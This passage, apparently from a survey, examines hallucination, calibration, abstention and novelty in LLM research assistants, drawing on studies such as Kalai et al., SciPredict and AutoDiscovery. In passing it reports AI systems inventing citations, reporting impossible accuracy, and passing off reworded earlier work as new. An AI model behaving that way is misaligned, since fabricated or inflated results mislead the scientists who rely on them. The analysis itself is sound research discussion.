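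A model first learns to predict text, and some facts appear in that text too rarely for it to learn them. Kalai and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Scientific papers contain many details that appear only once, such as the dose in a small trial, so the same argument should apply to those details.

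Later training could teach the model to say when it doesn't know an answer, but most tests reward guessing instead. They give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore gains 0.1 points on average by guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose between versions of a model, which favours the versions that guess.

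*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the argument, compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, yet o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy.

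Their remedy is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. Suppose the user wants an answer only if its chance of being right is above t. A correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t). If the model's chance of being right is q, the expected score for answering is

q × 1 − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t).

The expected score is positive only when q is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 preprint prints 2, but its formula gives 3, and the 2026 version also gives 3.) A model with a 60% chance of being right would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average, so it should decline. With an 80% chance, it would average 0.2 points and should answer.

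The threshold can vary with the use. A threshold of 0.3 might suit a list of papers that a person will look through. A threshold of 0.99 would be more sensible for a drug dose in a trial protocol, and the penalty for an error would then be 99 points.

### Do models respond to the penalty?

One objection is that research assistants write reports, which are rarely just right or wrong. Kalai and colleagues accept that their three categories ignore the size of an error and the many ways to hedge. If a single mistake made a whole paper count as wrong, an assistant that made 200 claims, each with an independent 99% chance of being correct, would have only a 13% chance of writing a correct paper, so it should almost never write one. Applying the rule to each claim avoids this problem but requires estimating 200 probabilities.

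A more serious objection is that a model may not take the stakes into account even when the prompt states them. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave models a choice between answering and declining, with penalties of up to 100 points for errors. At 100 points, a model should answer only if it is about 99% sure. The models almost never declined, and telling them to use their confidence when deciding made little difference.

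Wang and colleagues then enforced the threshold themselves, discarding any answer whose stated confidence fell below it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this raised the scores of all ten models at penalties of 10 or more. GPT-5-nano's score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.688 to −0.004. Even so, none of the ten scored above 0, the score for declining every question. Most of the models were small or cheap, so stronger ones may do better.

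*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that, in all four models it tested, both the model's stated confidence and the probability it assigned to its answer helped predict when it would decline. Both this and the previous finding can hold if models decline more often when their confidence is low but don't change their threshold for declining when errors have worse consequences.

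Training can change when a model declines to answer. An earlier attempt to train a model with varying penalties for wrong answers failed, and *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) identifies a likely reason in the training algorithm. The algorithm samples several answers to each question, scores them, subtracts the average score from each, and divides the results by the spread of the scores. If half the answers are right and half are wrong, the right ones get +1 and the wrong ones get −1, whether an error loses 1 point or 9. The model therefore got little indication that the penalty had changed.

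He and colleagues removed the division and gradually scaled down the largest penalties to keep the training stable. As the accuracy requested in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions a small model declined rose from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks. The accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, still 9 points short of the 90% target.

On SimpleQA the method mostly failed. Even a larger model trained the same way fell short of its targets, which averaged only 45%, by an average of 37 percentage points. He and colleagues note that errors on such questions usually come from missing facts, so the model has less information for distinguishing the questions it can answer from those it can't. References are facts of this kind, so an assistant that learns to decline will still need retrieval for its bibliography.

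### Calibration

The threshold rule assumes that the assistant knows its chance of being right. An assistant is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that claims it rates at 80% turn out to be correct 80% of the time. This invented record shows how to check:

| Stated confidence (%) | Claims | Correct | Observed accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | 29 | 58 |
| 80 | 100 | 66 | 66 |
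| 95 | 200 | 140 | 70 |

The assistant is nearly calibrated when it states 60% confidence but badly overconfident when it states 95%. A user who has seen this record could read "95%" as 70%. Under a threshold of 75%, none of the claims should then go into the paper, although the assistant would have included 300 of them.

Confidence scores need to be calibrated, but they also need to separate right answers from wrong ones. Of the 350 claims, 235 were correct, or 67%. If the assistant had given every claim a confidence of 67%, it would have been perfectly calibrated, but the scores would not have helped a scientist choose which claims to trust. Researchers use AUC to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, as in the tests of Co-Scientist's reviewer.

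The confidence that models express in words does poorly on this measure. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) compared it with the probabilities that models assign to their answers, using factual and academic questions. Stated confidence had an AUC of 0.53 to 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing, while the probabilities reached 0.62 to 0.80 after correction against known results. The probabilities are therefore the better choice when designers can get them, but many commercial models don't provide them.

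### Asking the same question repeatedly

Another way to estimate uncertainty is to ask the question several times and see whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues used in *Nature* in 2024 to detect hallucinations, measures the disagreement in meaning. Software first groups the answers, so that "the drug blocks enzyme E" and "enzyme E is inhibited by the drug" count as one. If a share pᵢ of the answers falls in group i, the entropy is

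H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

If five of ten answers name enzyme E, three name enzyme F and two name enzyme G, the entropy is about 1.03. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. A designer uses questions with known answers to pick a cutoff, and the assistant declines or searches again when the entropy is above it.

Kalai and colleagues tested a simpler version of this on four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and declined if it judged the two answers inconsistent. Every model made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers. The usual scoring would show only that the safer version was less accurate.

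Asking a model the same question repeatedly can detect answers that it makes up afresh each time. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* calls these confabulations, meaning arbitrary answers that differ between samples because the model has no stable belief. Many phantom references behave like this, since Xu and colleagues found that invented titles mostly change from run to run. But if a model has learned something false, it may give the same wrong answer ten times, which gives an entropy of 0. Asking other models may not help either, as with the exam question on which 37 models all chose the same wrong answer.

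The measure also suits facts better than hypotheses. Ten runs that propose ten different causes for a disease have high entropy, but a scientist wants variety when generating hypotheses. An assistant should apply the measure to the premises of each hypothesis, where there should be one answer.

### Can models tell which predictions to trust?

A scientist choosing an experiment wants to know how it will turn out, or at least whether the result is predictable. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested models' predictions with 405 questions about real experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Each question described the set-up and measurements and asked for the result. The experiments came from papers published after March 2025, and the models had no web search, so they had to predict the results instead of looking them up.

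The 15 models answered 14% to 26% of the questions correctly, and human experts working in their own subfields answered about 20% correctly. Multiple-choice questions with three or four options made up 40% of the test, so guessing on those alone would give a score of roughly 10% overall. The weakest models did little better than chance.

Models and experts also rated each question from 1 to 5 for confidence, difficulty and feasibility (whether the result could be predicted without doing the experiment). The models were about 20% accurate whether they rated a prediction as infeasible or highly feasible. Experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on questions they thought infeasible to about 80% on those they thought most feasible. Since experts averaged only 20% overall, the questions they thought most feasible can have been at most about a fifth of the total. A laboratory could still use the experts'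 ratings to decide which predictions to trust and so skip some experiments, but the models' ratings were no help with this.

Background facts chosen by experts raised the models' accuracy by about 3 percentage points and left their confidence roughly unchanged. When models wrote their own background notes, accuracy usually fell. This suggests that an assistant should not become more confident just because it has written a longer explanation.

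The models were also more accurate on questions that the human experts rated as feasible. It would therefore be sensible for the model to make the prediction and for an expert to judge whether the result is predictable at all. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are no longer the strongest, and a full research assistant could search for related experiments. Stronger models and search could both raise accuracy, but Sehwag and colleagues' results give no reason to assume that the self-ratings would also improve.

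### One hypothesis in three wordings

If a model's own confidence is a poor guide, the wording of a hypothesis should depend on the evidence. For example, Co-Scientist's leukaemia study suggests that KIRA6 works best on stem-like cells, but this claim rests largely on one cell line, so it should be worded tentatively.

| Wording | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| KIRA6 may work best against stem-like leukaemia cells. | A real source for each premise and a result that suggests the idea, such as one unusually sensitive cell line |
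| KIRA6 probably works best against stem-like leukaemia cells. | The same pattern in several stem-like lines and in cells from patients, compared with other leukaemia cells and healthy cells |
| KIRA6 works best against stem-like leukaemia cells. | Repetition by independent laboratories in cells from many patients, with tests that rule out other differences between the cells |

The published data support only the first wording. Even the third would be a claim about cells, and a claim that the drug helps patients would need clinical trials. Nature Asia's press release keeps to this distinction, calling Co-Scientist's leukaemia drugs "potentially beneficial" in cell lines and adding that they need rigorous preclinical and clinical assessment.

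Software could partly enforce rules for expressing uncertainty by allowing "probably" only when the record contains the required comparisons. It could also assign the word a probability, say 70%, and track how often those claims prove correct as results come in. But someone who knows the biology has to decide whether two cell lines are both "stem-like" or whether a control is fair.

### What people still have to decide

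Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay based on interviews with ten of its researchers and engineers, argues that agents have made ideas easy to produce, while testing them remains slow and expensive. Even an automated laboratory can speed up only part of the work, because cells need time to grow and chemical reactions to finish. The essay treats confidence as part of the same problem. AlphaFold provides a confidence estimate for each part of a predicted protein, which helps researchers see when to use another method. According to Google DeepMind, nobody has yet achieved comparable estimates for open-ended scientific reasoning. The company promotes such agents, so this admission carries some weight.

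The first decision for people is therefore which hypotheses to test by experiment. A likely hypothesis isn't always the best choice, because an experiment teaches experts little if they are already confident of the outcome. An experiment with an uncertain outcome may be worth months of work if the question is important. The choice also depends on cost, safety and what patients or funders need, none of which can be deduced from the literature.

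Experts do not always choose well. Gary Peltz of Stanford University picked two drugs for liver fibrosis from his own reading and experience, and neither showed any benefit in tests on human liver cells. Two of the three drugs that Co-Scientist picked showed a benefit. Five drugs are too few to establish whether Peltz or Co-Scientist chooses better, but the result is a reason to test some of a system's choices in the laboratory even when an expert prefers others. Testing them would also show whether selection by experts, which Co-Scientist's leukaemia tests relied on, improves the results.

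The second decision is which claims an expert needs to read. Vivek Natarajan, who co-leads Co-Scientist, warns in the essay that one invented claim "on page 10" can invalidate a whole output. Nobody can read everything with equal care, so the choice should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose checking a premise takes an hour and a false premise would waste 100 hours in the laboratory. If the check always finds the error, it is worth doing whenever the chance of error is above 1%. If it finds only half of the errors, the chance must be above 2%.

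By this reasoning, experts should first read the premises that the whole argument depends on, then the statements that interpret data in light of the literature, which were the least accurate kind of statement Kosmos made.

### Too slow, or only a formality?

Where the experiment is slow anyway, human checks sacrifice little of the speed that makes these systems useful. In the leukaemia study, for example, an expert chose the drugs in about three hours.

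It is stronger in computing and mathematics, where a test may take minutes. Thang Luong, who led the work on DeepMind's mathematics agent Aletheia, expects "proof indigestion", with AI producing results faster than people can review them. A computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, so people can concentrate on whether the theorem means what its authors intended and whether it matters. For computational experiments, a person could let the agent run freely and review only the claims that leave the system.

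Another objection to human checkpoints is that people will approve whatever they are shown. Few studies have directly measured how often scientists approve an assistant's mistakes. Related evidence is discouraging, since most of the non-existent citations in bioRxiv preprints remained in the published articles.

Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* reports that conference reviewers accepted three of four papers written by Carl, an AI system from the Autoscience Institute, with varying amounts of human help. This means that reviewers can't rely on AI-written papers looking weak. It isn't evidence that the reviewers trusted AI too much, because they didn't know that an AI system was involved, and the papers may have deserved acceptance.

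Expert readers can still catch problems that polished text hides. In Nihar Shah's tests, version 2 of the AI Scientist reported accuracy of 95% and sometimes 100%, which was impossible because the researchers had deliberately added noise to the data. A reader who knew about the noise could have rejected the result without opening the code. Reviewers at Sibyl's two human gates also caught superficial analogies.

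A laboratory can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting false claims in the drafts they review. Suppose it plants 20, and the reviewers find 12 of them along with 30 real errors. They are catching about 60%, so there were probably about 50 real errors, of which 20 remain. This estimate assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. The laboratory must remove every planted claim afterwards. If the catch rate falls over time, reviewers may have too much to read or may have begun to trust the system too readily.

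Reviewers also need enough knowledge to disagree with an agent. Google DeepMind warns that agents could de-skill new scientists before those scientists develop the judgement to use agents well, and suggests that graduate training may need periods of work without them. This would slow work somewhat now, but a human checkpoint is of little use if the reviewer has never done the work being checked.

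## Effects of grounding on novelty

Retrieval, critic agents, claim verification and abstention all favour statements that existing evidence supports. This is usually sensible, because a claim backed by several independent findings is more likely to be true than one with none. But a new hypothesis has little direct support, because researchers have not yet tested it and published the result. A control that treats missing support as a sign of error will therefore reject many new hypotheses along with false claims.

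Requiring sources conflicts with novelty mainly when the requirement applies to the conclusion of a hypothesis. Swanson could cite a paper for every premise about fish oil and blood. Only the link to Raynaud's disease was new, so requiring a source for that conclusion would have ruled the hypothesis out.

### Novelty, feasibility, diversity and truth

An idea can be new and still be useless, so a study of this trade-off has to measure several qualities separately.

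| Quality | Meaning | Common measures | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | How far an idea differs from published work | Expert scores, a search for the closest paper, distance between texts | New wording can pass for a new idea |
| Feasibility | Whether someone could test it with the time, money and equipment available | Expert or LLM scores, an actual attempt | A plan may look easy until someone tries it |
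| Diversity | How much the ideas in a set differ from one another | Share of ideas that are not duplicates, average distance between them | Only the wording may vary |
| Truth | Whether the hypothesis is correct | Experiments, later findings | Slow and expensive |

Novelty is distinct from feasibility, truth and diversity. A proposal for a perpetual-motion machine might be novel but is neither feasible nor true, while repeating a well-known drug trial is feasible and its prediction is probably true, but the idea isn't new. An assistant that produces 100 variations on one original idea scores well on novelty but badly on diversity. In computing research, where many ideas are methods rather than claims about nature, truth roughly corresponds to whether the method works.

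### What a literature filter removes

A filter can improve accuracy while losing the most original ideas. Suppose an assistant generates 1,000 hypotheses about a disease. Of these, 900 are close to known work, and 90 of them are true. The other 100 are far from known work, and 5 of them are true.

A filter then scores each hypothesis by its support in the literature. It passes 80% of true close hypotheses and 10% of false close ones. Remote hypotheses have less support, so it passes only 10% of the true ones and 1% of the false ones.

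| Hypotheses | Before filtering | True before | True after | False after | Share true after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to known work | 900 | 90 | 72 | 81 | 47 |
| Remote | 100 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 34 |
| All | 1,000 | 95 | 72.5 | 81.95 | 47 |

The share of true hypotheses rises from 9.5% to about 47%. A laboratory that tested the remaining hypotheses would need about two experiments for each true one, down from more than ten. But the filter has removed 90% of the true remote hypotheses. The 0.5 in the table is an average, and in 59% of such runs the filter would remove all five. A developer who looked only at the share of true hypotheses would not notice this loss.

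The filter passes true remote hypotheses ten times as often as false ones, but its bar suits ideas with a large literature. If a lower bar for remote hypotheses passed 60% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones, three true and 19 false remote hypotheses would survive, and the overall share of true hypotheses would fall only to 43%. The laboratory would have about 21 more hypotheses to test and could expect 2.5 more true remote ones.

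Nobody knows these rates for a real research assistant. Measuring them would require testing both the hypotheses the filter rejected and the ones it passed. A proper test of Co-Scientist's critic agents would require the same.

### Ideas that experts rated as novel

In the best-known comparison of research ideas from people and LLMs, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), experts rated the LLM's ideas as more novel. Forty-nine researchers in natural language processing each wrote one proposal for a new way of prompting LLMs, for example to reduce social bias or factual errors. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. An LLM then rewrote all the proposals in one style, and 79 reviewers scored them without knowing who had written them.

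The agent's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty on a scale from 1 to 10, and the researchers' ideas averaged 4.84. When one of the study's authors picked the agent's best ideas by hand, those ideas averaged 5.81. The agent's ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, 6.34 compared with 6.61, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The 49 researchers may not have offered their best ideas. Thirty-seven thought of theirs for the study, and on average they placed them at about the top 43% of their past ideas. The reviewers also often disagreed. When Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to pick out the best and worst quarters of the ideas, the other half agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The best LLM judge matched the reviewers 53.3% of the time and the AI Scientist's automated reviewer 43.3%, so a system that uses such a judge to choose its most promising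 ideas is choosing almost at random.

Overall review scores correlated strongly with novelty (0.73) and hardly at all with feasibility (0.10). Reviewers seem to have rewarded ideas that looked new, whether or not they were easy to carry out.

Most of the agent's ideas were also repeats. It generated 4,000 short ideas on each topic, but only about 200 were distinct, even though its prompt included the titles of earlier ideas and an instruction not to repeat them. Two ideas counted as duplicates if their text vectors had a similarity above 0.8.

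This agent retrieved up to 120 papers on a topic and put the titles and abstracts of ten into each prompt. Retrieval is therefore compatible with high novelty scores, at least in this field. But the reviewers saw no ideas from a version without retrieval, so the study can't show whether the papers made the ideas more or less original.

### The same ideas after experiments

A proposal can look original and promising because nobody has tried it. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out ideas from the earlier study, 19 written by people and 24 by the agent. The researchers received randomly assigned ideas on familiar topics and did not know who had written them. They spent an average of 103 hours each and could change experimental details but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers scored the resulting papers and code.

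| Score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | LLM ideas, before | LLM ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

All four scores fell significantly more for the LLM's ideas than for the human ideas. Afterwards the human ideas scored higher on all four, but with only 43 ideas, the difference was not statistically significant. So the LLM's advantage disappeared, though the results don't establish that the people had better ideas.

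Effectiveness ratings fell because, before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and judged how interesting it would be if it did. Afterwards they could see whether it had beaten a simpler method, how much computing it needed, and which comparisons were missing. In six of the LLM's projects, the researchers had also replaced an expensive human evaluation with an automatic one, but excluding them did not change the conclusion.

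The fall in novelty is more revealing, because the proposed methods stayed the same. Stricter reviewers in the second round can't fully explain the fall, since the human ideas kept their novelty score. The earlier score for the LLM's ideas probably reflected in part how the proposals read. If so, a filter or training reward based on such scores would encourage proposals that sound original.

The study covers one kind of computing research and a model from 2024. Si and colleagues note that ideas needing large datasets or long training might give different results. A newer model might also propose better methods. But comparing ideas before and after someone carries them out is a much better test than scoring the proposals alone.

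### Old methods in new words

Other researchers had already published some of the ideas that seemed novel. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to assume that LLM-written research documents had copied earlier work and to look for the source. The 50 documents were 36 new proposals written with Si and colleagues' software, four examples that Si and colleagues had published, and ten papers generated by the AI Scientist.

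Experts scored a document 5 if its method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and 4 if it combined large parts of two or three papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the earlier papers' authors, who confirmed a score of 4 or 5 for 12 of the 50 documents (24%). The figure rises to 36% when it includes claims whose source authors did not reply. Experts considered only two documents completely original.

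One of Si and colleagues' published examples, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", matched a 2023 paper on measuring an LLM's uncertainty. The paper used a "weighted adjacency matrix", a table of how similar the model's answers are to one another. The proposal called the same thing a "resonance graph". Reviewers in the original study did not spot the match, probably because their task was to score the idea, not find its source.

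The 24% has no human baseline because Gupta and Pruthi did not run the same search on human proposals, and people also reinvent existing methods. Telling experts to presume copying may have made them too ready to find it, and in four cases the source authors lowered a score by at least two points. The confirmed figure accounts for those corrections but could still be too low, because experts with limited time will miss some sources.

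The software meant to catch such copies did poorly. The proposal generator searched Semantic Scholar for similar papers and had an LLM compare them with each proposal, but this step removed only about 1% of proposals. To test the method directly, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o rewrite 480 real papers as disguised proposals:

| Information given to the detector | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, copies detected (%) | GPT-4o, copies detected (%) |
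|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source paper | 88.8 | 89.0 |
| The proposal and a search tool | 51.3 | 68.5 |
| The proposal only | 1.3 | 32.7 |

Both models usually recognised a copy when given the source, so the main difficulty was finding the source. Changed terminology makes that harder, because a search for "resonance graph" may not return a paper about adjacency matrices. OpenScholar and the commercial plagiarism checker Turnitin detected none of the 36 disguised papers they received, though OpenScholar was not designed for this purpose.

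Copying makes the trade-off worse than the invented example suggests. A disguised copy of a successful method is strongly supported by the literature because the original paper supports it, so a filter that favors well-supported ideas will tend to rank the copy above a new idea. Xiong and colleagues saw a similar effect when highly grounded answers turned out to paraphrase the supplied text. An assistant searching for earlier work should therefore try several descriptions of the same method.

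### Whether retrieval narrows the range of ideas

Retrieved papers might bias a model towards their ideas, or they might give it facts it would not have combined from memory. There is little evidence for either effect. In Xiong and colleagues' TruthHypo test, retrieved papers made GPT-4o slightly more cautious about proposing links, while a knowledge graph made it less cautious. However, a graph can only provide paths between concepts it already contains.

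Rodríguez Álvarez (2026), in *Hallucination as a Feature, not a Defect*, tested the effect of search more directly, though on a small scale. In the full system, one LLM speculates freely, a second criticises its ideas using web search, and a third condenses the criticism into instructions for the next attempt. After eight rounds, the system extracts and rates the final hypotheses. The experiment compared this system with a direct prompt, self-reflection (a model revising its own answer), and three versions that each lacked one component.

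The 180 runs covered six conditions and three problem blocks, with ten repetitions of each combination. Two blocks used the same problem, removing salt from seawater, with different random settings. The problem in the third was how to resolve deadlock in a parliament.

| Condition | Valid and novel (%) | Feasible (%) | Originality (0–1) | Diversity (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 14.4 | 67.8 | 0.389 | 0.776 |
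| Self-reflection | 65.6 | 95.0 | 0.622 | 0.790 |
| Full system | 44.4 | 94.4 | 0.652 | 0.766 |
| Without web search | 41.1 | 93.6 | 0.651 | 0.821 |
| Without condensed criticism | 46.7 | 96.7 | 0.607 | 0.733 |
| Without prompts from other disciplines | 56.1 | 100.0 | 0.647 | 0.818 |

Removing search left originality unchanged. Diversity was higher without search, but the difference varied so much between the three blocks that it could be noise. By contrast, the full system combined disciplines in rarer ways than the version without search. The critic could use search but the model that proposed the ideas could not, so the experiment tests grounded criticism more than grounded generation.

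Overall, the full system had slightly higher originality than self-reflection, but a smaller share of its hypotheses counted as both valid and novel, even though it used many more model calls. Rodríguez Álvarez suggests that the full system helps most when an idea has to meet physical or legal constraints. On desalination, for example, a direct prompt produced a way to pump seawater with electromagnetic fields, which does not remove the salt, while the full system proposed trapping water in crystals that exclude salt and float. But self-reflection still had a higher share of valid and novel hypotheses on desalination, at 75.0% compared with 56.7% for the full system.

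All these scores should be read with caution. An LLM judged feasibility, and originality was measured by comparing word counts. A hypothesis scored as original if its words differed from those in the answers to simpler prompts, so calling an adjacency matrix a "resonance graph" would have raised the score. No expert searched the literature for earlier versions of the ideas, and three blocks are too few to generalise from.

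Rodríguez Álvarez also argues that training models to avoid hallucination makes their ideas more conventional. The experiment does not test this, because it compares ways of organising the same models. To test it properly, researchers would train one copy of a base model for factual accuracy and leave another copy without that training. Experts would then compare the two copies' hypotheses and test some of them.

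*Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models* (2025) likewise treats some hallucinations as potentially useful, because a statement that does not follow from the training text may be a new hypothesis to test in the laboratory. This is a reasonable argument for letting a model guess, but it does not justify accepting invented references or results.

### AutoDiscovery and the search for surprise

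A system can also look for ideas that contradict expectations and test them against data. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Ai2 and the University of Massachusetts Amherst that receives a dataset but no research question. The system proposes a hypothesis, writes and runs code to test it, and uses the result to choose what to explore next.

AutoDiscovery measures surprise by how far a result changes an LLM's belief. It first asks the model n times whether the hypothesis is true and counts the k "yes" answers. It then shows the model the results, asks n more times, and counts k′ "yes" answers. A Beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a probability, represents the belief at each stage:

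before: Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k)

after: Beta(1 + k + k′, 1 + (n − k) + (n − k′)).

The average of Beta(a, b) is a/(a + b). Suppose the model outputs "yes" 3 times out of 10 before the test and 9 times out of 10 afterwards. Its belief moves from Beta(4, 8), with an average of 0.33, to Beta(13, 9), with an average of 0.59. The size of the surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, which is about 1.8 here. The result counts as a surprise because the average crossed 0.5. An increase in the model's certainty about what it already believed would not count.

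The hypotheses form a tree, and each new one builds on a chain of earlier experiments. The search favors branches that have produced many surprises but gives a bonus to branches it has rarely visited, so that it doesn't concentrate on one productive idea too early. On 21 datasets, with 500 hypotheses each, this method found 5% to 29% more surprises than other search methods.

Agarwal and colleagues asked annotators with a master's degree or doctorate in science or engineering whether the hypotheses surprised them too. The annotators found 67% of the hypotheses surprising when the search followed changes in the model's belief, compared with 11% when it followed the model's direct answers about whether a hypothesis was surprising.

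But the annotators did not find more surprising hypotheses more valuable. Their average ratings were between 0.73 and 0.76 for interest and between 0.78 and 0.80 for usefulness, whichever measure guided the search. Agarwal and colleagues take this as a sign that interest and usefulness are too subjective to guide a search. The result also means they have no evidence that more surprising hypotheses are more worth pursuing.

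Results in cancer research suggest the same. In *Surprisal-based large language models reveal immunologic insights in lobular breast cancer*, Majumder, Linak and colleagues ran AutoDiscovery on data from 1,097 breast cancer patients. Without guidance, it tested 100 hypotheses. The analysis made 27 of them seem more likely, but the researchers judged none of the hypotheses clinically useful.

A breast cancer specialist then spent about four hours writing short notes on 26 of the 27. With these notes, AutoDiscovery tested 500 more hypotheses. The hypothesis with the third-largest rise in belief was that two immune checkpoint genes are more active in invasive lobular carcinoma, a less common type of breast cancer, than in the usual ductal type. Drugs that act on this checkpoint already exist, and several trials of them have excluded patients with lobular cancer.

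The notes probably helped, but the second run also tested five times as many hypotheses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the notes. The finding has moderate support. In a separate European dataset, both genes were slightly but significantly more active in lobular tumours. The team also found more of the relevant immune cells in 12 lobular tumours than in normal breast tissue, but that comparison did not include ductal tumours. Earlier targeted studies had already pointed to stronger immune responses in lobular cancer, so the hypothesis was closer to the existing literature than its surprise score might suggest. GeekWire reports that the paper is a preprint on medRxiv.

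Ai2's *The hard parts of AI-assisted science* (2026) acknowledges that AutoDiscovery produced hypotheses that were statistically surprising but made little biological or clinical sense. This is likely because surprise is defined relative to the LLM's expectations, so a result may be surprising because the model lacks knowledge that every specialist has. A strong pattern can also come from how people collected the data. For instance, if one hospital contributed mostly advanced tumours, its name would predict survival without revealing anything about the disease. And with 500 hypotheses tested at the usual 5% threshold, about 25 would pass by chance even if all were false.

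AutoDiscovery recognises some established knowledge. Ai2 reports that the system reproduced known results, such as the finding that BRAF gene mutations are more common in younger melanoma patients, and marked them as unsurprising. Its developers don't treat surprise as proof of a discovery. In The AI Economy's *Ai2’s AutoDiscovery Uses AI to Find Hidden Hypotheses in Big Data*, Bodhisattwa Majumder says that a surprising result is "worth looking at" and that one or two such results might merit a paper.

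### Free generation followed by strict checking

The usual compromise is to let one part of a system speculate and have another part check the results. The generator can then propose an odd idea without first finding a paper that supports it, and the checker keeps the system from presenting that idea to the reader as fact. AutoDiscovery and Rodríguez Álvarez's system work this way, and Co-Scientist largely does too.

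Whether this preserves novelty depends on what the checker requires. If it requires literature support for the conclusion, it acts as the same filter as in the invented example and removes the remote ideas one step later. Doubling the number of remote hypotheses to 200, with ten true, would raise the average number of true survivors from 0.5 to 1.

Giving the generator more freedom may also lower the share of its hypotheses that are true. Suppose it produced 1,000 remote hypotheses, of which only ten were true. The same filter would pass one true hypothesis and about ten false ones, so only 9% of those that passed would be true, compared with 34% before. Researchers might have to test all of them to find the true one.

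An LLM critic may add a bias toward safe ideas. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites research in which LLM reviewers focused on technical validity and gave novelty less attention than expert reviewers did. Such a critic could easily rate a sound variation on a known method above an original idea with a gap that an experiment could fill.

Strict checking reduces novelty less if it requires sources only for the premises. The conclusion should predict something that an experiment could refute. Lack of direct support should count against the conclusion only when someone is deciding how many resources to risk on it. This approach still excludes ideas that rest on an untested premise, unless the assistant labels that premise as a hypothesis too.

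Some evidence suggests that strict verification need not reduce performance. ScientistOne matched or beat human experts on all five of its computing tasks despite its many checks. That comparison involved whole systems, so it doesn't show how the checks themselves affected performance.

Those tasks came with an automatic evaluator that quickly scored even strange programs. A high score counted even if no paper had described the approach, so literature support never had to substitute for testing the idea. Most of the verification came later and checked the paper's claims about the program.

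Open scientific hypotheses rarely have such an evaluator. A claim about why a disease progresses may take years to test, and until then a system can rely on little except the literature and somebody's judgement. Si and colleagues similarly distinguish coding and mathematics, where a system can use the results of each attempt to improve its ideas, from open-ended research, which has no objective measure of success. They suggest training models to predict an idea's effectiveness from the results of past projects. Such predictions would save a lot of work but would probably be least reliable for ideas unlike anything in those projects.

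Hypotheses about existing data fall between these cases. AutoDiscovery's code could quickly establish that a pattern was present in data from 1,097 patients, but the oncologist still had to decide whether the pattern meant anything. At Ai2's event on AI in science, Hoifung Poon of the biotechnology company Recursion said that work people already know how to do is fairly easy to verify, while an unexpected mechanism usually needs further analysis and replication.

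Where no quick test exists, a laboratory can rank remote hypotheses separately and reserve some experiments for them. In the invented example, 20 experiments on filtered close hypotheses would find about 9.4 true ones. If the laboratory instead used five of those experiments on remote hypotheses that passed the lower bar, it could expect to find about 7.1 true close hypotheses and 0.7 true remote ones. This is worthwhile if a remote discovery is worth at least three and a half times as much as a close one.
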